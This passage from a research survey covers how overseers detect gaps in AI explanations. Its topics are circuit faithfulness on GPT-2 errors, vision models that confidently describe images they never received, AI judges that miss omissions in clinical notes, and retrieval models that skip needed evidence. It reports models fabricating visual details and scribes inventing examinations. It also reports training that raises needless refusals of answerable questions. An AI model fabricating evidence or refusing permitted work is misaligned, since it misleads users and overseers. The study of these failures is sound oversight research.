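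Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the model Qwen3-8B for the native language of an essay's writer, the period of a book and the age group of a blogger. With almost every phrasing of the question, the model did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. So the activations contained information that the model failed to report when asked directly.

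Bazzani and Mossing give three possible reasons why a description might leave something out: the activation doesn't contain it, training doesn't reward mentioning it, or the describing model hasn't yet learned to report it. They found signs of the second reason in the book test, where the descriptions became less helpful for dating books as training went on, even though they became better at rebuilding activations. The first reason may apply to the blogger's age, because neither longer training nor access to more layers improved the results. No method of this kind can recover information that the activation lacks, because these tools produce their text from the activation alone, as *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes.

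### Circuits that are right when the model is wrong

Some explanations use the model's own components as their vocabulary. A circuit, for example, is a small set of components that is supposed to carry out a task. To test a circuit, researchers typically replace the outputs of all the other components with averages or with values from another prompt, then check whether the circuit still behaves like the full model.

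*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested how often circuits give the same answer as the full model, separately for the model's right and wrong answers. In the main task, GPT-2 Small completes a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a bone to". The right answer is Anna, but the model chose the repeated name in 884 of 100,000 prompts. Four circuits, one found by hand and three by software, matched the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of its correct answers but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The hand-found circuit scored 0.956 out of 1 on a standard measure of faithfulness but reproduced 15.2% of the errors.

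When there are only two names to choose from, a circuit that doesn't reproduce an error gives the right answer. An overseer who used the circuit to investigate a mistake would usually find that the circuit didn't make it.

The rarity of errors doesn't fully account for this. On a set of science questions, 38% of the examples used to find a circuit for the model Gemma were errors, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of correct answers but only 54.4% of wrong ones. Wrong answers also tend to be close calls, which any approximation can easily flip. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that were equally close, several gaps on the science questions shrank, but those on the names task remained. In one exception, a circuit for a task about Python documentation reproduced more of the errors (69.4%) than of the correct answers (65.6%).

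Giving errors more weight in the search for a circuit raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. Restoring some of the components that the handmade circuit had left out worked better. The researchers added 63 combinations of a component and a position in the sentence, then tested the expanded circuit on 26,000 new prompts. It reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced a median of 29.3% of the errors.

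The restored components also showed that the object had influenced which name the model chose, an influence the original circuit left out. In 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors, the extended circuit switched to the right name when the researchers replaced its information about the object, such as "bone", with information about "snack". This result comes from one circuit in a small, old model, so it isn't clear how often such a repair would work elsewhere.

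### Two different gaps

In the reward-model audit and the names task, the model had information that the explanation's vocabulary had no word for. A system may also lack the concept itself. If an X-ray network discards bone density, a dictionary can still rebuild its activations perfectly, every attribution graph can still be free of error nodes, and a circuit can still reproduce every mistake. All these measures compare an explanation with the model, so they can't detect what is missing from both.

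Detecting that gap requires information from outside the network. Yeh and colleagues note that researchers can compute completeness for a dataset without any network, by testing how well the concepts predict the correct label. If labelled findings predict a disease much better than the network does, the network probably lacks or ignores some of them. A more specific test is to train a simple classifier to detect one concept from the network's activations. If that classifier fails but one that uses the image succeeds, the network has probably lost the concept or encodes it in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

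| Measure | Concept the model has but the vocabulary lacks | Concept the model lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | Shows that something is missing, unless a correlated concept replaces it | Cannot reveal it |
| Reconstruction error | Shows how much is missing, but not what | Cannot reveal it |
| Error nodes | Show where something is missing, except in attention patterns | Cannot reveal it |
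| Free-text description | May name it | Cannot reveal it |
| Agreement on the model's errors | Shows that the circuit leaves out a cause of the errors | Cannot reveal it |
| Concepts' accuracy compared with the network's | Cannot reveal it | Suggests a gap, if the concept is on the list |
| Classifier for one labelled concept | Shows that the model has it | Suggests that the model lacks it |

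## Tests of vision models that answer without seeing

Anyone can test a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text, by asking about an image without attaching one. This check is cruder than looking for a lost concept inside the network, but it doesn't require access to the model's activations. The model should reply that there is no image, but Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that leading models usually described one anyway. They call a confident description of an image the model never received a "mirage".

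### Questions with the image removed

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, licence plates and floor plans, and sent them to vision models without any images. GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. A reply that did neither counted as a mirage. The models tested, since superseded, included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they produced mirages more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models.

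The mirages were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342" and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. Given the same question about a tissue slide, GPT-5 identified kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle, and each described the right microscopic features for its answer. In practice, this could happen whenever an upload fails. Mirages were less common in the companies' chat apps than through their programming interfaces, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the message was enough to bring them back.

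The invented medical images also tended to show disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. "Normal" was among the most common single answers, but the model gave a disease much more often, including heart attacks and melanoma.

### High scores without images

Mirages can also be correct. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images, and on average the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without them. Some of this accuracy is luck, because a model that picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time. The table shows GPT-5.1's results on three of the benchmarks, corrected for chance by assuming four options per question on MMMU-Pro and five on the others.

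| Benchmark | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without | Share kept | Share kept after correcting for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |

About half of the model's advantage over random guessing therefore came from the text of the questions and from what it already knew.

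To find out how far text alone could go, the researchers trained a small text-only language model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On a held-out test, it beat every leading vision model they compared it with and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. It had learned regularities in how the benchmark's questions and answer options were written. Those regularities would not help with a real patient, so the result discredits the benchmark as a test of vision and is little evidence of how skilled radiologists are.

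Accuracy fell when Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. On MMMU-Pro, the model did worse in 23 of 30 subjects, better in five and the same in two. The researchers suggest that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from the question, while a model that proceeds as if it had an image also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. They didn't examine the model's internals, so this explanation is an inference. But the fall in accuracy does mean that asking a model to guess underestimates how much it can answer without the image.

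One proposed way to clean a benchmark is to delete every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. Doing this with three models removed about three-quarters of the questions in each benchmark. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of questions, so the share removed doesn't measure how many questions give away their answers.

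### Why the written reasoning did not reveal the missing image

In the mirage cases, the models' reasoning described an image that would support the chosen answer, and seldom mentioned a shortcut such as "this is usually the answer to questions like this". Asadi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between these descriptions and the ones models wrote when given a real image. Even the text-only model wrote explanations comparable to the benchmark's human-written ones.

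A model asked about a chest X-ray is likely to continue with a description of lungs whether or not an X-ray is attached. Its reasoning would reveal that the image is missing only if training had taught the model to check for an image and report the result.

Ordinary training gives a vision model little reason to use the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compares the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. Training penalises a model more when it gives the right answer a lower probability. The difference between the two models' average penalties equals the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose the right answer to a question is "no" for 90% of images. A model that ignores the image and always gives "no" a probability of 90% has an average penalty of 0.47 bits, so even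 a model that reads images perfectly can improve on it by only 0.47 bits. If the answer were "no" for half the images, the difference would be one bit.

The usual training data also contain no questions with a missing or mismatched image, so training doesn't penalise a mirage. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then answers as if it had the image most likely to accompany the question. People tend to add images to a collection because they show something noteworthy, which would explain why the invented scans show so much disease.

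### Looking for mirages in the activations

A model's internal state might reveal a mirage even when its text doesn't. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, tested this on two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL, for answers given with the image present. Nobody can directly observe whether such an answer relied on the image, so as a proxy they compared it with a second answer generated without the image. They labelled the original answer mirage-like if the second gave the same result in similar words, and grounded if the second stated that the image was needed.

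The researchers then looked for pairs of questions about the same image where a slight rewording changed whether the answer was labelled mirage-like or grounded. Simple classifiers trained on the activations for these pairs distinguished the two kinds of answer with 57% to 81% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The upper end is probably optimistic because it comes from the attention component with the best test score out of many. A classifier that used only the words of the answers was 45% to 67% accurate.

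Another set of classifiers used the difference between the activations with and without the image, and reached 97% accuracy. This result may be partly circular, because the label depends on how the two answers compare, and the activations came from runs that included those answers. The classifier could do well just by detecting that one answer was a refusal.

A more fundamental problem with the labels is that a model may give the same answer with an image and then without it, even if it used the image the first time. For example, it may look at an X-ray and correctly find it normal, then give the same answer without the X-ray because most are normal. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. They also hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model builds a false image internally and one in which it answers from the text alone.

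### Checking the image from outside

A separate program can compare the image with the question before anyone sees the answer. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) built such a detector on CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions. They tested it on 19,004 cases, divided equally among the right image, a wrong image from the same field, a wrong image from another field, and a blank one. On its own, Claude Opus 4.8 answered without expressing uncertainty in 76% of the cases with a wrong or blank image, and GPT-5.4 did so in 97%. Those rates probably include some answers that correctly described the wrong image, since the scoring checked only for uncertainty. The detector alone let through 10% of the wrong or blank images. On one collection of chest X-rays, however, its score was no better than chance at telling the right patient's image from another's.

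Another method samples 11 answers per case from the same model and measures how much they disagree. It ranked valid and invalid cases correctly only 61% of the time, where chance is 50%. The detector does better because it processes the input again with a different encoder.

### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues tried to remove mirages through training. They first trained the part of the network that connects vision to language to match each question with its correct image. Then they trained the language model on each question with four images: the correct one, a blank one, a wrong one from the same field and a wrong one from another field. It had to give the usual answer for the correct image and refuse to answer for the other three.

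They applied this method in 15 training runs on ten open models. Before training, the models produced mirages for 45% to 88% of the blank and wrong images, and afterwards for 3% to 18%. The judge was stricter than the human annotators about what counts as a mirage, so all of these rates are likely to be somewhat high. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four runs, show where the method is weak:

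| Image supplied with the question | Error | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image from another field | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image from the same field | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image | Needless refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

A scan filed under the wrong patient's name belongs in the third row, and is the kind of mistake an overseer would want the model to catch. People find these cases hard too. Two annotators disagreed about 46 of 140 answers to wrong images from the same field, but only 13 of 140 answers to blank images.

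Needless refusals also varied between runs, from 3.5% to 25% for this model. One run on another model, InternVL3-8B, cut mirages to 3% but made the model refuse 44% of the questions that had a correct image. Its accuracy on those questions fell from 53% to 36%.

Further experiments showed that the training needed the wrong images. Training on only correct and blank images eliminated mirages on blank images but left a mirage rate of 92% on wrong ones. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about a valid image left an overall mirage rate of 77%. The model seems to learn to decline in the situations it was trained on, but not to check more generally whether it has the evidence to answer.

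### When the image is there but a detail is lost

Someone who sends a model an image can easily discover that it is missing, but will find it harder to notice when the right image arrives and the model's encoder barely distinguishes it from a visibly different one.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) introduced a way to find such pairs. The method encodes each photograph in a large collection twice, once with CLIP and once with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without any text. It then finds pairs whose CLIP encodings have a similarity above 0.95 out of 1 but whose DINOv2 encodings have a similarity below 0.6. People inspect each pair, identify the visible difference and write a question about it, such as whether a dog is facing left or right.

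The resulting test has 150 pairs of images, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs. Every model except GPT-4V and Gemini, the strongest at the time, scored below that. A model that can't distinguish the two images could be expected to score this low, because it tends to give the same answer for both, and one must be wrong. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. GPT-4V often supported its wrong answers with invented visual details.

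The search can only find differences that the second encoder registers, so it can't find any that both encoders miss. Because a similarity of 0.95 is short of identical, the first encoder's encodings may also still contain a trace of the difference.

*What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) locates the loss more precisely. It collected questions that three small open models got wrong on the full image and right after zooming in on the relevant region. In one condition, the software had shrunk the image to a seventeenth of its pixels before the model received it. Enlarging the relevant part of the shrunken image, without restoring any lost pixels, fixed 47% to 73% of the errors, depending on the model and benchmark, while enlarging a random region fixed 1% to 3%.

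Enlarging a shrunken image adds no information, but it spreads the same pixels over more tokens. Where enlargement corrected an error, the detail had survived the shrinking but was lost in the representation. Correcting 23% to 50% of the errors required new pixels, so in those cases the detail was lost at the input. A reader can't tell from the wrong answer alone which kind of loss occurred.

A detail can also get through the encoder without affecting the answer. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each image that a question was about. Across six open models and three benchmarks, the probabilities for the model's next word hardly changed in 40% to 97% of cases. For 83 such cases, Zhang trained simple classifiers on each model's vision encoder, and they told blurred images from clear ones with 72% to 79% accuracy. The models' top answer changed in only 2% to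 11% of the same cases. This suggests that the encoders had registered the blur, but it doesn't prove that they had encoded the detail the question was about.

### What models report about details they missed

Vohra and Xu tested how recent commercial models respond when a detail disappears in *Know When to Zoom* (2026). The companies' software often shrinks a large photograph before the model receives it. If an aerial photograph is 8,000 pixels wide, a car that takes up 20 pixels of that width is only about 6 pixels wide in the version Claude receives, and the user gets no warning.

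The test consisted of 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photographs. Every question included the option that the image did not show enough detail to tell. A detail counted as lost if a model answered the question wrong with the whole photograph but right with the photograph cut into tiles. The models also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and in the table, high confidence means 70 or more.

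| Model | Answered that it could not tell | Wrong with low confidence | Wrong with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49% | 46% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52% | 0% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57% | 0% | 43% |

For the Claude models, an unsure reply is a useful warning. Sending the tiles only after such a reply gave accuracy within 1.4 percentage points of always sending them. The Gemini models gave confident wrong answers for nearly half of the lost details. Both sets of figures may be too favourable, because an explicit "cannot tell" option invites the model to admit a gap, unlike a request for a free-text report. The selection also leaves out cases where the detail was lost but the model guessed correctly.

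The format of the question also matters. When Vohra and Xu asked the models to read printed codes that were far too small, the models almost never claimed to have read them. Unlike a list of options, a code offers no plausible guess. *TRAPSBench* (2026) found that models detected impossible questions, such as one about the weight of a colour, about four times as readily as they detected missing visual evidence.

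When a model lists the objects in an image, the ones it missed don't appear, so an incomplete list can look complete. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-6.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, on tasks such as finding every copy of a symbol in an architectural drawing. The models missed objects that covered too few tokens, and they missed more when a single request contained too much to search. Newer models needed fewer tokens per object. In the most successful case, splitting the images into suitable overlapping views raised the share of objects found from 62% to 90%.

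### Removing or altering the input

To test whether a statement in an explanation depends on the image, an overseer can change the image and see whether the statement changes. Suppose a vision-language model reports that a patient's pelvis has "normal bone density", and the overseer wants to know whether this report is evidence against Paget's disease.

The overseer first sends the same request 20 times without the X-ray. The wording has to stay the same because telling the model the image is missing changes how it answers. Then the overseer sends X-rays of 20 healthy pelvises and 20 with known Paget's disease, each in a new conversation. The table shows three possible results, with invented numbers. Each cell is the number of reports, out of 20, that state bone density is normal.

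| Input | Model that answers from the text | Model that registers a pelvis but not its density | Model that registers density |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Healthy pelvis | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Pelvis with Paget's disease | 19 | 18 | 2 |

Removing the image identifies only the model that answers from the text. The model that misses density passes this check because it correctly replies that there is no X-ray, but its statements about density provide almost no information. If one patient in 100 has the disease, a patient whose density this model reports as normal still has about a 0.95% chance of having it. With the model that registers density, that chance falls to about 0.1%. These estimates are rough because they are based on only 20 X-rays of each kind.

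Testers should start a new conversation for each image. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 687 pairs of images for *VisualFLIP*, in which a small edit changes the right answer to the same question. Qwen3.6-Plus answered both images correctly for 80% of pairs when it received them separately, but for only 49% when it received the edited image after answering about the original in the same conversation.

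Models differed widely on the same benchmark. Among pairs where the model got at least one image right, GPT-4o gave the same answer for both images 50.6% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 13.1% and GPT-5.5 5.8%. Zhu and colleagues scored only the answers, but *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to explanations by editing objects in a picture and checking whether the explanation mentions the evidence that changed the prediction.

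Passing the test doesn't prove that the model perceived the right thing. Kimi K2.6 rarely repeated an answer in *VisualFLIP* (2.9% of cases), yet it got both images right for only 42% of pairs. A model may also have reacted to something else that differed between the images. Editing software can leave visible traces, and X-rays of diseased patients may come from a different hospital than those of healthy patients. An overseer can partly control for this by making an edit of the same size to an irrelevant part of the image, as Ge and colleagues did when they enlarged random regions for comparison.

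A pass also applies only to the factor the overseer changed, at about the severity tested. A model that recognises advanced Paget's disease may miss an early case, and its success with bone density doesn't show whether it would notice a small tumour.

A failed test is easier to misread. If a report stays the same after an edit, the encoder may have lost the detail, or it may have registered the detail without affecting the text, as in Zhang's experiment. The overseer shouldn't rely on the statement in either case. Enlarging the region might fix the first problem but may do nothing for the second.

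## Tests of language models on missing text and missing evidence

A missing sentence is harder to notice than an image missing from a request, because the text around the gap may still read normally. Language models now review medical notes, answer questions from files of evidence and check other models' explanations, and all of these tasks require them to notice what is missing.

### Finding deleted lines

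*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability in its simplest form. The researchers gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The 4,302 test cases used poems, sequences of numbers and code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share software. A short program could solve every case by comparing the two versions.

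The score is the harmonic mean of the share of missing lines that the model listed and the share of its listed lines that were really missing. If ten lines are missing and a model lists eight lines, six of which are really missing, the shares are 60% and 75% and the score is 67%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71%. It scored 87% on poems but 31% on code changes, where no model exceeded 40%.

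Fu and colleagues then reversed the task for three of the models by inserting lines from Harry Potter into the poems and code changes. The models scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code at finding the inserted lines, whereas they had scored 30% to 74% on poems and 29% to 36% on code at finding deleted lines. The gap is very large, although the comparison is a little unfair because a line from Harry Potter stands out in a computer program even without the original.

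The researchers suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Each token has a key, a vector that the network compares with a query from the current step, and a close match gives that token more influence. A deleted line has no tokens in the copy, so there is no key to match. To test this idea, Fu and colleagues put the marker "missing line" wherever they had deleted one, and the average scores rose:

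| Model | Lines deleted | Lines replaced by a marker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5% | 52.1% |

This fits the attention hypothesis but doesn't prove it. The marker also shows where each gap is, which would make the task easier for a person too. The deleted lines still have keys in the original document, so a model could find them by looking up each original line in the copy. Reasoning models may do something like this, because their reasoning was often several times as long as the document.

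The better models can now detect simple deletions. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) reran AbsenceBench with Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers. On code changes it scored 23% or 45%, depending on how the researchers had rebuilt the test from the original paper, so the code test is harder and its results are sensitive to the set-up. The AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still ranks only the 14 models from the original study, so its top score of 71% understates what later models can do. Performance can still depend on superficial features of the text. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3.0 Flash on legal and mathematical documents with broken-up words. As the share of broken words increased, the models first got worse at finding missing text, then better.

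In these tests the model has the complete original, but someone reviewing an explanation usually has only the source material and has to work out what a complete account of it would contain.

### AI judges of clinical notes

Doctors increasingly use AI scribes, products that listen to a consultation and draft the medical note for the doctor to sign. To check the drafts on a large scale, companies use an AI judge, a second language model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured how well such judges detect omissions. They did the study at Composo, which builds AI evaluation tools, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. They published the benchmark, the prompts and the judgements, and one of their own production judges was among those that did poorly.

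The test needed notes with exactly one known error. Fox and colleagues could not treat clinicians' notes as correct, because all 98 that they audited had material discrepancies with their transcripts, averaging 7 to 11 per note. They therefore had a model list the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and had three further model calls criticise the list. On consultations for which people had already written such lists, this procedure recovered 646 of 650 facts. A model then corrected the clinician's note against the list. The researchers used the corrected note as the "clean" version and made a flawed version by removing, adding or altering one fact.

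Removing a fact was difficult because about a third of the facts in the clean notes appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed verification. The researchers also built pairs in which a fragment or a full restatement of the fact remained. They built 500 pairs in total, 298 with an omission and 202 with an addition or alteration, and used 495 in the main evaluation.

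The eight judge designs differed in whether the judge checked only for unsupported statements or also for missing ones, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it was asked once or eight times. The main measure is how often a judge rates the flawed note below its clean version, with ties counting as half, so guessing scores 0.5. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Two of them showed a similar gap when run with a Gemini model instead of a GPT model.

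In practice, a judge sees one note and has no clean version to compare it with. Tested this way, the design that did best on the paired measure flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A similar design using Gemini did better, flagging about 20% of flawed notes and at most 4% of clean ones, so the result for single notes depends on the model.

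Unlike the models, people may not find omissions harder to catch than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other planted errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. But that study used a different task, and Fox and colleagues did not test people themselves.

### Remedies that did not work

Telling the judge to look for missing information as well as unsupported statements increased both correct detections and false alarms. When the judge gave a single yes-or-no answer, its detection rate for omissions rose from 9.6% to 40.3%, and its false alarm rate rose from 8.9% to 31.8%. Replacing the yes-or-no answer with a score reduced both rates, and combining eight answers helped only slightly.

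The instructions for Composo's production judge included a line stating that omissions are not errors. Deleting the line lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%, while adding an explicit instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%. All three versions wrongly flagged 12.1% of clean notes, above the 10% that Fox and colleagues regard as the limit for practical use.

They also used software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt in response to the judge's mistakes. None of the improvements held up on consultations that the software had not used. But one of the winning prompts included an instruction to list the facts in the transcript and check the note for each one. The judge could not follow this instruction while the software was rewriting prompts, because the researchers had not let it reason before answering. When they reran the prompt and let the judge reason first, it caught more omissions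 than with any other method they considered usable.

### One presence check, step by step

A judge asked "is anything missing?" has no particular statement to look for. In a presence check, the judge instead determines whether one named fact appears. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that runs a presence check for every important fact in a consultation.

One of the facts they deleted was a positive Murphy's sign. This is a sharp pain when the patient breathes in while a doctor presses below the right ribs, and it suggests an inflamed gallbladder. Suppose the doctor says during the examination that the sign is positive. The check then works as follows:

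1. A model reads the transcript without the note and lists about 39 facts, including "Murphy's sign positive", with the doctor's words as evidence.
2. A second call removes duplicates and unsupported facts and grades the rest by severity. It grades this one critical, because a doctor who didn't know about it might treat the patient differently.
3. A third call looks in the note for each fact. The examination section mentions only a soft abdomen, and nothing else in the note refers to the sign, so the verdict is "absent".
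4. Because a critical fact is absent, the pipeline flags the note and shows the missing finding, its grade and the quotation from the transcript.

The pipeline's last step, which flags a note if any critical fact is absent, caught 20.6% of omissions in a test on 47 consultations kept out of the prompt search. Flagging notes that covered a low share of the facts caught 7.6% with the same rate of false alarms, because one missing fact in 38 barely changes the share. Clean notes covered 95.3% of the facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%.

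The list of facts accounts for only part of the improvement. On those consultations, an ordinary judge scored 0.57 on omission pairs. Giving it the list while still asking for one overall score raised this to 0.63, and asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. Extra reasoning also helped the ordinary judge, but with both extra reasoning and the list it reached only 0.70.

The table compares the pipeline and the rewritten prompt with the best of the original eight designs on the main evaluation set.

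| Method | Omissions caught | False alarms | Paired score, omissions | Paired score, additions and alterations | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.63 | 0.94 | – |
| Pipeline of presence checks | 24.6% | 2.7% | 0.80 | 0.66 | $0.45 |
| Rewritten prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 0.67 | 0.98 | $0.046 |

The rewritten prompt catches more and costs a tenth as much, but it returns only a score, so the doctor has to search for the problem. The pipeline identifies the missing fact, but it detects invented content poorly because an invention doesn't reduce the share of true facts the note covers. Anyone using the pipeline therefore also needs an ordinary judge.

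Neither method makes an unflagged note very reassuring. If 15% of notes omit something important, the formula for silence puts the chance that an unflagged note does so at 14.8% with the ordinary judge, 12.0% with the pipeline and 10.6% with the rewritten prompt.

### Facts that survive under another heading

Both methods fail when a fact missing from one part of a note still appears in another. Of the 57 such cases in the evaluation set, the pipeline flagged none and the rewritten prompt flagged four, about as many as its false-alarm rate would produce. In 55 of the 61 such cases in the full collection, the fact still appeared under a different heading. For example, the examination section might no longer record Murphy's sign while the diagnosis still cites it, so the presence check correctly finds the fact.

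It is debatable whether this is an error. Someone who reads the whole note will probably find the information, but someone who turns straight to the examination section will not. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they haven't tested this.

Results on real notes also differ from those on the benchmark. The researchers ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes, using the rules they had set on the constructed pairs. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a known omission and 22.4% of the others, while the rewritten prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of the flags on the other notes may be correct, because the earlier review that cleared those notes counted omissions by a strict standard. After the researchers raised the rewritten prompt's threshold for flagging, it flagged 32.2% of the notes with a known omission and 5.2% of the others. A hospital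 would therefore need to calibrate the method on its own notes before relying on it. In 34 of the 45 notes with a known omission that the pipeline flagged, it named the fact that the earlier review had found missing.

### How often deployed scribes leave things out

The real notes came from a companion study, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes in twelve passes and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important. Two AI reviewers then tried to refute each of the important ones, and a third settled disagreements. The panel upheld 618 findings, which affected 177 notes, or 31.3%. The rate falls to 24.8% if invented identities and dates are excluded, since none of the products had access to a patient record that would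 have supplied names and dates.

Some of the omissions were serious. In one consultation, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note gave only the resulting advice and left out the diagnosis. The largest group of findings concerned allergies and medication. One note recorded a new prescription but no allergy information, although the doctor had asked about allergies and the patient had answered. Two products also invented physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

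Only 23.1% of the findings were omissions. In the human audits that Fox and colleagues review, omissions made up 54% and 83% of the errors in two commercial products, 76% across five platforms and 86% in notes by ChatGPT-4. The AI reviewers may partly explain the difference, since they upheld only 6.1% of the proposed omissions, compared with 32.2% of the proposed dosage errors and 24.6% of the proposed fabrications. They may have the same weakness as the judges, but they also had instructions to reject anything immaterial, and more of the proposed omissions may have been trivial. The rates per note are much closer. The census found an omission in 15.4% of notes, and physicians in a trial who assessed their own AI-drafted notes reported omissions in 18%.

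The headline rate also depends heavily on the reviewers' instructions. When Fox and colleagues changed only the instruction, from strict to lenient, the share of 1,295 sampled candidates that reviewers upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a failure. A physician coauthor upheld 20 of 21 findings, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample. But the clinicians also accepted all 13 rejected candidates that the researchers had mixed in, so the strict count may be too low, or clinicians may tend to agree with any error suggested to them.

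### Evidence that a model never read

Unlike a scribe, which receives the whole consultation, a model that answers from a collection of documents may lack evidence that nobody gave it or that it never opened. Atanasova and colleagues studied the first case in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022). They removed words, phrases or sentences from the evidence for a claim and asked people whether the rest was still enough to decide it. The fact-checking models of the time detected insufficient evidence in 63% of cases when a date was missing, but in only 21% when an adverbial modifier was missing.

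Diehl and Lim (2026), in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, studied a model that is given a question and the titles of 10 or 20 paragraphs, chooses up to six to read, and keeps a list of what it still needs to find out. A separate call to the same model then answers the question from the chosen paragraphs. One question asks for the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. The model needs one paragraph that says his mother was Eleanor de Bohun and another that says Eleanor had a sister, Mary.

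Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini each answered 3,000 questions in this way. Of the 6,000 answers, 2,758 did not match the reference answer. In 1,248 of these cases (45%), the model had failed to open at least one paragraph that it needed, even though it was available. The share ranged from 8% to 68%, depending on the model and question set, and was highest for questions that could require four of 20 paragraphs.

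The missing paragraphs caused some of these errors, but not all. When Diehl and Lim supplied them and asked for a new answer, 335 of the 1,248 answers became correct, compared with 17 when they repeated the request without new evidence. Supplying the paragraphs fixed about 12% of all the wrong answers. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the scoring required an exact match and rejected some correct answers that were worded differently.

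The models were not good at recognising when they needed to read more. In a further experiment, they could ask for up to two paragraphs beyond those they had already read. They asked for more on 2,915 of the 6,000 questions, but had missed a necessary paragraph in only about half of those cases. The extra reading corrected 211 answers and made 83 correct answers wrong.

In this system, the model cites the sentences that support its answer. The software accepts citations only to sentences the model has opened, so an unread paragraph can't be cited, and the citations can all be genuine even when the answer is wrong. The overseer can still find what the model didn't read by comparing the log of opened paragraphs with the full list of titles, because that list comes from outside the model. If the model had to search for its own sources, documents it never found would not be on any list.

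### Who draws up the list

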